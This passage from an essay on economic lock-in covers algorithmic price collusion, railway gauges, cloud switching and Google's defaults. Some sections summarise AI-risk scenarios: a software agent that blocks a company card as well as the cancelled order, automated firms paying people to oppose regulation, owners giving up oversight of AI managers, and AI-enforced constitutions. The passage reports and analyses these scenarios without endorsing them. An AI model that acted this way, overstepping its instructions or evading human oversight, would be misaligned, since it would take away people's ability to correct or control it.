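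The pattern suggests that the higher margins came from the way the stations' prices affected each other. If the software had simply helped each station find a better price, stations with no competitors and lone adopters should have gained too. The researchers could not tell whether the software punished price cuts, because they could not force a station to make one or inspect the programs.

### Punishment or poor exploration

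High prices can persist because the algorithms stopped experimenting too soon, even when a price war after a cut looks like retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examine this possibility using the same market as Calvano and colleagues. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, switched off learning and repeated the forced cut. They found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices returned to their old path, after about five rounds on average.

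They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price from £1.78 to an average of about £1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in the same market. It weakens the argument from overshooting, because a price war that follows a rise as readily as a cut is hard to explain as a way to discourage cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that this does not rule out punishment, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual price.

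The return to the old price is also weak evidence that the algorithms learned to punish departures from it. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance of this kind. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested tables filled with random numbers, which had not learned to punish anything. Prices returned in 70% of trials with these tables and took 14 rounds, compared with 99% and five rounds with trained tables. A single return is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with a trained table as with a random one.

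A punishment should also make cutting the price unprofitable. The forced one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each rival's fixed table, and that plan earned on average 17.5% more than the algorithm's usual behaviour.

Both results can be true because a seller who knows the rival's table can choose what to charge after the cut. Suppose the usual price earns £32 a round. A cut might earn £40 in the first round, then £24, £27 and £30 as prices recover, for a total of £121 over four rounds instead of the £128 from keeping the usual price. But if some other price in the second round earned £28 and brought the rival straight back to the high price, the seller could cut again in the third round. Alternating between £40 and £28 would earn £136 over four rounds.

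Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both algorithms were playing their best response to each other. This was true of only one of the 1,024 new pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one price change at a time along the usual path, which would miss a plan that required several. They also trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the best plan still earned 10.4% more. Five pairs are too few to establish the exact figure, but shorter training does not seem to explain the whole disagreement.

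On this account, the algorithms keep prices high partly because they never discover the better plan. They make fewer and fewer random choices during training, so most of the table receives few updates after they settle into a routine. Other work supports the idea that weak exploration can be enough to produce high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes research by Abada and Lambin in which algorithms reached high prices only when their exploration was limited. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can reach high prices without punishment under some conditions, and that under others they learn to punish a price cut forever.

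Evidence also supports Calvano and colleagues' view. Profits fell sharply when the algorithms could not remember past prices or gave little weight to the future, as we would expect if the threat of a price war matters. Profits were also higher in sessions where the algorithms responded more harshly to a price cut. The best reading of the two sets of results is probably that the rival's response does discourage a simple price cut, but poor exploration keeps the algorithms from finding more complicated plans that would be profitable.

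### What brings the old price back

In the forced-cut test, each algorithm looks up the last pair of prices in its table and charges the price listed as the best reply. A few such steps restore the old price. The algorithms can do this with a fixed strategy learned in advance, without having to recognise that someone has disturbed the market or work out how to undo the disturbance.

Such a strategy fails to keep prices high when the algorithm is paired with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs, with learning still switched off. The average price fell from 67% of the way between competition and monopoly to 13%, and it stayed low. This happened because each algorithm's table contained replies that worked only with the partner it had trained with. Disagreement about what to charge was not the cause, since the price fell just as far when both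 algorithms had previously settled on the same high price.

When Calvano and colleagues left learning on, newly matched pairs of algorithms raised their prices again, but only by changing their strategies. This is closer to what we would expect of a defended target, which comes back by new means when the disturbance changes. However, two algorithms that each learn to increase their own profit could produce the same recovery without either aiming at the old price. A forced price cut that lasts one round cannot test for this kind of recovery, because prices return to normal long before the algorithms can learn anything new.

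## When a locked-in outcome behaves like a defended target

The trained pricing algorithms restored a high price with replies they had learned beforehand. A company that wanted to keep the price high could have tried something else when those replies failed. Three questions help to tell an outcome that somebody would fight for from one that merely comes back:

1. Does the outcome return after a disturbance?
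2. Does it return after disturbances of different kinds, by different means?
3. Does something detect the threat and adjust its effort to match?

An outcome is a *defended target* only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If only the first answer is yes, the outcome may be *held by inertia* or *restored by reaction*, depending on what everyone else does. Inertia holds the outcome when one islander strays to the right-hand side of the road, the other drivers carry on as before, and the stray driver moves back to avoid a crash. Reaction restores the outcome when one pricing algorithm cuts its price, its rival changes its own price according to a fixed rule, and both prices climb back.

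### A marble in a bowl

Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to say what makes a process goal-directed. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines an answer that Ernest Nagel and others took from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Nagel looked for two features. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same state by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts to events that would otherwise keep it from that state. The blood of mammals, for example, is about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

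A marble in a bowl has both features too. It rolls back to the bottom from any side, however often someone pushes it away. Nagel admitted that if nearly every process that settles down counted as goal-directed, the concept would be "superfluous". The same objection applies to describing a locked-in market as if it had a goal, which may add nothing to calling it stable.

Nagel tried to exclude a marble in a bowl from goal-directed systems by requiring several independent forces. Bedau replies with increasingly elaborate pendulums as counterexamples. In one, a steel bob hangs above a magnet, so gravity and magnetism both bring it back to rest, but adding the magnet has not given the pendulum a goal. Bedau concludes that no condition on how a system works is enough to give it a goal, and that a goal also needs a beneficiary. If an animal used the marble in its bowl as an organ of balance, the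 marble would roll exactly as before, but its movements would now serve a purpose.

Someone who wants to change a market can treat a beneficiary as a clue that someone is defending the outcome, but not as proof. Every islander benefits from having a settled side of the road, yet nobody has to defend it. And if the marble rolls the same way with or without a beneficiary, knowing there is one does not help us predict where it will roll.

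Unlike Nagel, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield thought that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to other processes whose inner states resemble wanting (Okasha 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). Nagel objected that nothing inside a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. Woodfield's idea fits companies better, because they employ people who want things and write them down. An investigator can therefore search budgets, emails and instructions to software, as well as the market's behavior, for evidence that someone is defending the locked-in outcome.

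Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology report facts, reflect a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or serve as a useful shortcut. A useful shortcut is enough for studying markets. Describing an outcome as a target is worthwhile if it helps us predict the response to a disturbance that nobody has tried yet. "The traffic wants to stay on the left" fails this test because we can already make the same predictions from the drivers' payoffs.

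The target is also easy to misidentify. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they keep the brightness around them roughly constant, although the benefit probably comes from something that usually accompanies that brightness, such as safety from predators. Similarly, a company that keeps restoring a high price may be protecting its profit. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the market so that a lower price earned more, then see whether the company kept its price high or lowered it to protect its profit.

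A single recovery is weak evidence of a defender. Suppose a market with only fixed reactions would recover from an unfamiliar kind of disturbance 30% of the time, and a defended market 90% of the time. One recovery then triples the odds that there is a defender. Recoveries from three unrelated kinds of disturbance multiply the odds by 27, which would raise a 10% probability to 75%. Three recoveries from the same kind would be much weaker evidence, because a fixed reaction that worked once will probably work again. Failure to recover does not rule out a defender, since the defender may have been too weak.

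### Sorting the earlier cases

The table applies the three questions to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Returns after a disturbance? | By different means? | Detects and adjusts? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Yes, unless most drivers switch | No | No | Held by inertia |
| QWERTY keyboard | It outlasted Dvorak's challenge | No | No sign of it | Held by inertia |
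| Britain's coal wagons | They outlasted early reforms but not nationalisation | No clear case | Little sign of it | Held by inertia |
| A name shared by software agents | Yes, unless a large enough minority holds out | No | No | Held by inertia |
| Pricing algorithms with learning off | Yes after a cut or a rise, no after a change of partner | No | Only by a fixed rule | Restored by reaction |
| Pricing algorithms with learning on | Mostly, even after a change of partner | Yes, by learning new replies | Each adjusts to its own profit | Borderline |
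| A firm that refuses compatibility, then cuts prices | Often | Yes | Yes | Defended target |
| A constitution that an AI system enforces (hypothetical) | Yes, if the system works as intended | Yes | Yes | Defended target |

The borderline case resembles the plankton. If demand changed so that a lower price earned more, we would expect the algorithms to learn to charge less.

A case can also move down the table over time. An outcome that began by accident and that nobody has yet needed to protect may gain a defender in at least three ways. Its beneficiaries may pay to protect it, somebody may instruct an agent to preserve it, or so many firms may profit from it that when one stops defending it, another takes over.

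### Beneficiaries who pay

Existing legal rights protected Britain's coal wagon owners, but most beneficiaries of a locked-in outcome have to spend money to protect what they have. Suppose a technical standard earns its owner £50 million a year, which is worth about £500 million today at a 10% discount rate. The owner's expected loss is £10 million from a reform with a 2% chance of destroying this income, and £100 million from one with a 20% chance. The owner has reason to spend up to the expected loss to stop a reform, so it has reason to spend more as the threat grows.

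Defence is less likely when the benefits are thinly spread. If 1,000 small firms shared that £100 million loss equally, each would lose £100,000. If stopping the reform cost £5 million, no firm would gain by paying for it alone, so the reform might go through even though the firms' combined loss would be twenty times as large.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could make this sort of protection much more effective. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes, and they note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. Their larger argument is about what has limited such influence. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers,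 taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of American GDP for over a century.

If AI did most of this work, that need would disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might resemble a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, those that refuse lose business, and the winners can use their money to shape policy in ways that make them richer.

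Remedies can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would have an income again but would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. At first, human influence might keep shrinking only because companies were reacting to one another's costs. In the most extreme version of the scenario, however, states use AI to pursue their own survival and treat people as a threat, and the outcome would then be a defended target.

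*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for including only positive feedback. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

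The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, elections and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But they say much less about what people would do as they noticed they were losing these powers. Like an AI company's lead, the loss of influence compounds only if the feedback driving it is stronger than the forces opposing it, and nobody has measured either.

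Jedlička also describes how employees of AI companies, the firms that serve them and the owners of their infrastructure could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend the system, since they share an interest in its growth. People who had lost work or independence to AI might organise against it. Their resistance might stop an outcome from becoming locked in, but it might also give the beneficiaries a common opponent, and so a reason to cooperate that they had previously lacked.

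### Agents with orders to preserve

People can also create a defender, deliberately or unintentionally. Suppose a company tells a software agent to keep the company's spending with approved suppliers. A team orders from a new supplier, and the agent cancels the order. The team then pays by company card, and the agent finds the unusual charge and blocks the card. A fixed rule that rejected unapproved orders would have missed the card payment. The manager who wrote the instruction was worried about fraud, but the agent now protects the old suppliers from competition, changing its methods as teams try different ways to buy from others.

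*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers the same possibility on the scale of a country or the whole world. MacAskill, who summarises its argument in Forethought's essay on path dependence, thinks that human rulers have had limited control over the future because they die, cannot fix the values of their successors, and cannot build institutions that will reliably represent their goals after they are gone. An institution run by AI could escape all three limits.

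The AI system that enforces a constitution in MacAskill's example would settle disputes about what the text means and watch for attempts to build police or military systems loyal to anything other than the constitution. MacAskill compares reloading the system's original version to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way. Each would need to verify that the other's military and law-enforcement systems followed the treaty, and MacAskill expects that this would require a better understanding of how AI systems work inside.

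A goal can include preserving the goal itself. MacAskill imagines a person who can edit their own preferences and chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. This person would resist any later attempt to change their mind, as well as their own doubts.

Some of these outcomes would need no defence once they were in place. A dictator who could design future citizens could give them values that support the regime, and would then have no rebels to watch for. Judged by the three questions, that regime would persist through inertia, even though someone had built it deliberately.

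The argument depends on AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers gave them, and on makers powerful enough to hold off everyone else. MacAskill is not confident that this will happen, but thinks it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in the decades after artificial general intelligence arrives. Reliable copying would also preserve mistakes, so if the makers described their constitution badly, the system would enforce the bad description just as reliably.

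### When any firm can fill the gap

An outcome can survive the loss of every individual who supports it, as long as others take over. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps.

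Suppose a company stops using AI for a certain job, and ten other firms could each do the job with AI. If each has an independent 20% chance of finding this worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes over the job is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With 30 firms it is 99.9%. So persuading one company to stop would achieve almost nothing. But if a law changed the payoff for all the firms at once, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the practice could end everywhere. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

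An outcome that nobody is aiming at can therefore return in new ways, because each obstacle creates an opportunity for a firm that can get around it. Each firm acts only when doing so is profitable, whereas a deliberate defender may also accept a loss today to keep the outcome in place.

Critch's main example is a set of stories about a *production web*. In the first, companies buy AI tools that recommend better business decisions, and then let the tools manage staff directly. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without any outside company. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so they struggle to prove in court that the companies have harmed them. By the time people realise that the companies are not working towards their long-term wellbeing,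 they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

In the second story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the rest either follow or fall behind. All three stories end the same way. Critch describes competitive pressure as a *control loop* that keeps favouring faster production, whichever company or institution supplies it, but advises against treating the process itself as an agent.

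A single author wrote these stories, so their agreement is not evidence that the ending is likely. Their details still matter for the three questions. The first three stories require little more than firms reacting to competition. In a fourth, automated organisations give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and publish news that makes people feel good about the new economy. These organisations anticipate a threat and pay to prevent it, so the outcome has become a defended target.

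Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, replied that the stories leave out a step. If every company's AI served its owners, those companies would also automate, trade and grow, but their owners would still receive the proceeds. Competition may force firms to produce efficiently, but it does not determine who gets what they produce. If people ran short of food or oxygen, AI systems that served them would work hard to secure more.

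Christiano also thinks that looking after people would barely weaken a firm against its competitors. Suppose one firm reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a little on its owners and grows by 9.9%. After a century, the second is still 91% as large as the first. If it spent enough to cut its growth to 5%, it would be only 1% as large. The objection is therefore strong only if people's needs take a small share of what firms earn.

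Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but was more worried about the early years. A board might tell its AI manager to consult it less often because rival companies decide faster. Every board might want the others to slow down, yet fail to reach an agreement with them. If an AI manager's decisions drift one point a month from what the owners want, and each board meeting corrects half of the accumulated drift, then with monthly meetings the drift never exceeds 2 points. With yearly meetings it can approach 24, and with no meetings it grows without limit.

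Christiano seems right that competition does not by itself take wealth away from a firm's owners. For the production web to form, owners would have to give up oversight and then fail to recover it, even after things started to go wrong. The most useful evidence would be records of how often people review the decisions AI makes for their companies, and whether they do so less often when competition increases.

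### A subsidy to a rival platform

The three descriptions predict different responses to the same policy. Suppose a million people use platform A and nobody uses its rival, B. Both charge £30 a year and cost almost nothing to run. Each percentage point of market share makes a platform worth £1 a year more to each user, so A is worth £100 a year more than B. Every year 200,000 contracts expire, spread evenly across the market, and those customers choose whichever platform is the better deal. The government wants more people on B, so it offers a subsidy to anyone who chooses it.

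If inertia holds A in place, the subsidy only has to be slightly larger than A's lead. An offer of £101 in the first year gives B 20% of the market and shrinks the lead to £60. Offers of £61, £29 and £3 are enough in the next three years. The programme costs £38.8 million and leaves B with 59% of the market, and B's share then grows without help. But if the government stopped after the first year, the next customers would choose A, and B's share would fall from 20% to 16% and then to 13%. Because A would recover without anyone's help, we can't use the first question to identify a defender.

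Now suppose A's pricing software takes £10 off the price for renewing customers whenever a rival becomes cheaper. The subsidy has to be £10 larger in each of the four years, so the programme costs £46.8 million. The government can work this out after one year, because the software always responds in the same way. It could also remove A's advantage by ordering the two platforms to let their users contact one another, which the software has no way to counter.

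An owner who was determined to keep the market would be much harder to beat. A earns £30 million a year, which is worth about £300 million at a 10% discount rate. When the government offers £101, the owner can keep the renewing customers by taking only £2 off the price. If the government raises its offer to £131, the owner can take £32 off, in effect paying customers £2 each to stay. This costs £6.4 million a year, far less than the £300 million it protects. If the government bans such discounts, the owner can pay app developers not to work with B. If the government orders the platforms to connect, the owner can challenge the order in court or make the connection slow.

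| What the government does | A is held by inertia | A is restored by reaction | A is a defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers slightly more than A's lead | B grows | The offer falls £10 short | A's owner outbids it |
| Raises the offer by £30 | B grows | B grows | A's owner raises the discount |
| Orders the platforms to connect | A loses its advantage | A loses its advantage | A's owner looks for another obstacle |
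| Puts a neutral trustee in charge of A, then repeats the first offer | B grows | The offer still falls £10 short | B grows |

The second and third rows distinguish a defence from a fixed reaction. An owner defending the outcome increases its discount as the subsidy rises, and creates a new kind of obstacle when the government tries a new kind of policy. It should also stop spending when the government gives up, since there is no longer anything to defend against.

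The trustee in the last row helps identify who is defending A's dominance. If B grows once the owner has lost control, the owner was holding it back. If customers still stay with A and new obstacles keep appearing, the resistance must come from elsewhere. Perhaps app developers, advertisers and repair shops all earn more while A is dominant, and each protects its own income. Removing them one at a time would then achieve little, and the government would do better to change whatever makes A's dominance profitable for all of them.

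## How locked-in outcomes come to an end

Even very old lock-ins have ended. American railways gave up track gauges they had used for half a century, and Sweden moved its traffic to the other side of the road in one morning. A method of ending lock-in works if it overcomes whatever keeps the outcome in place, so one that succeeds in one market may fail in another.

| What holds the outcome | What can end it | Example |
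|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits for everyone else | A common date | Railway gauge in the American South, Sweden's roads |
| Parts have to fit each other | A converter between old and new | Electricity supply |
| The old option has far more users | A much better replacement | DVD after VHS |
| Leaving a supplier is expensive | Rules that make moving cheaper | Cloud computing in the EU |
| Law or ownership blocks change | New laws or owners | Britain's coal wagons |
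| An owner fights to keep it | Limits on what the owner can do or gain | Google's search defaults |

### One date for everyone

Early railway builders in the United States expected to serve local traffic, so each company's chief engineer chose a gauge without much thought for other lines. Later railways usually copied their neighbours, which produced large regions, each with its own gauge. The most common was George Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches, which spread in large part because engineers elsewhere took the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830 as a model. Puffert notes that Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build that railway wanted 5 feet 6 inches.

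By the early 1880s most American railways outside the South had moved to Stephenson's gauge, while most southern track was still 5 feet wide. At the border, steam hoists lifted each freight car so that workers could swap the wheels underneath.

A railway that changed its gauge alone could gain little or even lose money. Suppose a border railway carries 50,000 tons of freight a year to its own towns and another 150,000 tons that continue on a second railway into the interior. Each change of gauge costs $1 a ton, and the two railways split this cost equally for the interior freight. Converting the track would cost each railway $60,000 a year in loan payments.

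| Who converts | Border railway's yearly gain | Interior railway's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Border railway only | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Interior railway only | −$75,000 | −$135,000 |
| Both | $65,000 | $15,000 |

If only the border railway converts, interior freight still has to change gauge once, further down the line. If only the interior railway converts, its freight has to change gauge twice. Neither railway will convert first, but both want to convert once each is sure the other will.

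Most of the large southern railways could make such an agreement through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. Its members agreed on the change in July 1885 and met again the following February to plan it (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*). They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard for the same trains to run on both. Crews prepared the track and altered some of the rolling stock in advance. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886, and over the next two days workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track that could take standard trains rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

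Gross measured the effect by comparing rail with steamships, which never had to change gauge, on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, the estimates imply that rail freight rose by 50% and steamship freight fell by 30%. The effect faded at about 700 to 750 miles, as expected if changing gauge along the way had added a fixed cost that mattered less on a long journey. But total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel hardly changed its prices, so customers seem to have gained little. Investors expected the railways to do well. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had returned 17 percentage points more than the general movement of railway shares would predict.

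Gross argues that the cartel also made the conversion worth paying for. In Gross's model, competing railways never convert together, because they would pass their savings on to customers and be unable to recover the cost of moving the rails. But the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, which did not belong to the cartel, had already converted in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that the others might have followed eventually. The cartel probably made the conversion faster and larger, but it may not have been necessary for the conversion to happen.

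Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a date set by the government, although 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum had chosen to stay on the left. But Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and more than 90% of Swedish drivers already had cars with the steering wheel on the left. Baldwin, in *Sweden changes to right-hand driving*, adds that accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than cross-border traffic. Parliament approved the switch in 1963. Early on 3 September 1967, the few drivers allowed on the roads stopped at 4:50, crossed to the right and waited until 5:00 to drive on.

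As on Arthur's island, drivers then kept to the new side without a subsidy. Popular Science reports that road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967. Accident rates had returned to their old level by 1969, which suggests that deaths fell largely because drivers were unusually careful for a while.

Waiting had made the switch much more expensive. Officials had estimated its cost at 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959. The final cost was 628 million, according to an article on Pocket. Some of the increase was inflation, but Sweden had also acquired many more cars, signs and junctions. It saved money by leaving its railways and the Stockholm metro on the left, since they did not share track with anything that had moved.

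Setting a common date for everyone to switch does not make the switch worthwhile if it costs more than it saves. Spain's railways still use a wider gauge than France's, and Puffert reports that an estimated cost of $5 billion has ruled out conversion.

### Converters

A converter lets people replace an old system one piece at a time. In the earlier factory example, a better type of machine would have saved £20,000 a year but did not fit the other nine. Suppose the machines stand in a line and a converter between an old machine and a new one costs £15,000 a year.

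A new machine in the middle of the line would need two adapters, which cost more than the £20,000 it saves. A new machine at the end needs only one adapter, so it is worth buying. When its neighbour wears out, the factory can replace that too and move the adapter one place along. The factory can change the whole line without stopping work for a weekend if the machines wear out in a convenient order, such as from one end to the other. If adapters cost £5,000 each, the order does not matter, because two cost less than a new machine saves.

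Electricity supply in the United States changed in this way. Early power stations produced direct current, which was hard to send far, while alternating current could travel long distances. Customers had motors and wiring for one or the other. The rotary converter, which Charles Bradley patented in 1887, could turn either current into the other. A company could therefore build a large alternating-current station outside a city and still supply customers who had direct-current equipment.

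David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, first published in English in 1988, argue that the converter connecting alternating and direct current systems helped alternating current to spread and drive out direct current between 1890 and 1910. Berg (1988), describing their work in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, points out that the device worked equally well in both directions but affected the two systems differently. Once they could be connected, new investment went to the system that was better for new power stations.

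A converter can also prolong an incompatibility. The southern railways used hoists to swap the wheels on freight cars, which let freight cross the border without unloading and allowed the two gauges to coexist. But swapping the wheels was expensive. One southern railway spent $32,365 on it in 1884, three and a half times its net income that year. Cars on mismatched wheels also had to travel slowly and could tip over on bends. A cheaper hoist would have given the railways less reason to move their rails, and Berg warns more generally that converters can weaken the incentive to agree on a standard.

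Software that runs CUDA programs on other companies' AI chips would make it easier to switch from Nvidia. But if it worked well, programmers could continue writing for CUDA, and Nvidia would keep some influence over how those other chips had to behave.

### A replacement good enough to win without users

An installed base protects an old product against a slightly better one, but not necessarily against a much better one. In Puffert's version of Arthur's model, technology A starts out worth 10 to its natural supporters and is worth 20 to them once it has 100 adopters. To compete for them, a new technology with no users would have to be worth 20 from the start, twice what A was worth when it was new. Every further adopter of A raises that figure.

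DVD replaced VHS for watching films despite the enormous number of VHS recorders in people's homes. It had a sharper picture, needed no rewinding and took up less space. Buyers did not have to guess which kind of DVD would win because, as Puffert notes, suppliers jointly offered a common standard from the outset. They could also keep their VHS recorder next to the new player, so they could still play their old tapes.

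Lock-in can also end because the old option gets worse. Cowan and Gunby found that farming districts locked into one method of pest control sometimes abandoned it when a new pest arrived or the existing pests became resistant to the chemicals. The farmers still had to coordinate, but keeping the old method no longer looked safe.

### When a subsidy works

The timing of a subsidy can matter more than its size. In Puffert's example, the market tips when technology A or B gets 20 adopters ahead. Suppose the government prefers B and pays 1 to everyone who chooses it. During the subsidy, A needs a lead of 30 to win, and B needs only 10. The government stops paying once B is 20 ahead and can win without help, or once A is so far ahead that nobody accepts the subsidy.

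| Position when the subsidy starts | B's chance without it | B's chance with it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is 10 ahead | 75% | 100% | 10 |
| A and B are level | 50% | 75% | 158 |
| A is 10 ahead | 25% | 50% | 205 |
| A is 20 ahead | 0% | 25% | 153 |
| A is 30 or more ahead | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The subsidy adds 25 percentage points to B's chances in each of the first four rows, but it costs by far the least when B has nearly won already. This agrees with Arthur's advice that tilting a market works especially well when the market is already close to settling on the preferred option.

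Larger subsidies can reopen a settled market, but their effects are hard to control. If A is 100 adopters ahead, a subsidy of 7 for each adopter of B changes nobody's choice. A subsidy of 12 wins over even the people who naturally prefer A. After 120 more adopters, B is 20 ahead and the government has spent 1,440. It can then stop paying, and B will still take the rest of the market. A subsidy of 10 lets each group follow its own taste for a while, but A's lead then wanders until it reaches 80 or 120, and the market tips again. A government that wanted both technologies to survive would have to keep adjusting the subsidy.

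Acting early is cheap, but the government then knows little about which technology deserves help. In 1987 David called governments in this position "blind giants", because they have the most power over the outcome when they know least about how to use it. Suppose that while two technologies are level, the government subsidises the one it thinks is better. If it is right half the time, the better one wins 50% of the time, the same as with no subsidy. If it is right 80% of the time, this rises to 65%. By the time everyone knows which is better, a small subsidy may no longer have any effect.

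A government that changes its mind can also leave people with useless equipment. David called these people "angry orphans". In 1945 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved FM radio to different frequencies and made half a million receivers obsolete. According to a history cited by Berg, politics and economics, including the interests of the young television industry, mattered more in the decision than the technical arguments.

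Arthur considers letting early users of a promising technology collect payments from those who come later, as a patent does. Competitors could get around a narrow right with a slightly different design, while a broad one, such as a right covering all steam-powered cars, would discourage anyone else from developing them.

### Moving between cloud providers

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud provider that also stores their data. If moving that data is expensive, a customer may stay even when another provider has better models. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to reduce this cost. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* explains that a provider must help a departing customer move and must supply the customer's data in a common, machine-readable format. Providers can charge for the move until 12 January 2027, and after that they may still charge a proportionate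 penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. The rules cover providers outside Europe if they have customers in the EU, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*.

Transfer charges may be only a small part of what a customer pays to switch providers. Suppose a company could save £50,000 a year by switching, but would have to pay £40,000 in transfer charges, a £60,000 penalty and £100,000 to rewrite and test its software. Abolishing the transfer charges cuts the total from £200,000 to £160,000, so the company recovers its money in a little over three years instead of four. A company whose contract is about to expire has no penalty to pay, so abolishing the charges cuts its total by a larger proportion.

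The rules are also unsettled. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand to move its data. In November 2025, two months after the rules took effect, the European Commission proposed to relax them. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* reports that most custom-made services under older contracts would be exempt from the switching duties, but not from the gradual removal of charges. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) says cloud switching was still a central point of dispute in June.

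There is no good measurement yet of whether the Data Act has led more customers to switch or has lowered prices. An older American rule gives some reason for optimism. In 1993 businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T reduced its margins on contracts with toll-free service relative to contracts without it. So customers can benefit from an easier exit even if they never leave. But unlike a phone number, which works the same on any network, software written for one cloud often needs changes to run on another.

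### Google's search defaults

Google's lead in search depends partly on users' habits and partly on what Google pays to preserve them. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Its contracts made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and it paid more than $26 billion for such placements in 2021.

A 2025 field experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues helps separate users' habits from their preferences. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only about one percentage point. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. Many people whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. These users had stayed with Google out of inertia, so switching them once was enough to end the lock-in.

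In the actual market, Google can respond by paying to remain the default. Suppose a phone maker's default is worth $10 billion a year to Google and $4 billion to a rival that earns less from each search. Google can win the contract for slightly more than $4 billion each time it comes up for renewal. A campaign that persuaded a million people to try Bing would not change that. To weaken an incumbent that can outbid its rival in this way, a court has to limit what the incumbent can buy or enable the rival to bid more.

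Mehta's remedies of September 2025 do some of each. Google may no longer make exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini app. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, which could help them improve their products and so earn more from each default. The final judgment, in December, limited default contracts to one year. But Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for defaults. One reason for allowing the payments was that ending them could hurt the phone makers and browser developers who receive them, and who therefore also had an interest in keeping the arrangement.

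Mehta also gave weight to AI chatbots, which had become a new source of competition since the case began. If people switch from search engines to chatbots, that may weaken Google more than the court's orders do. But Google could use the same distribution to promote Gemini, which is why the ban on exclusivity also covers Gemini.

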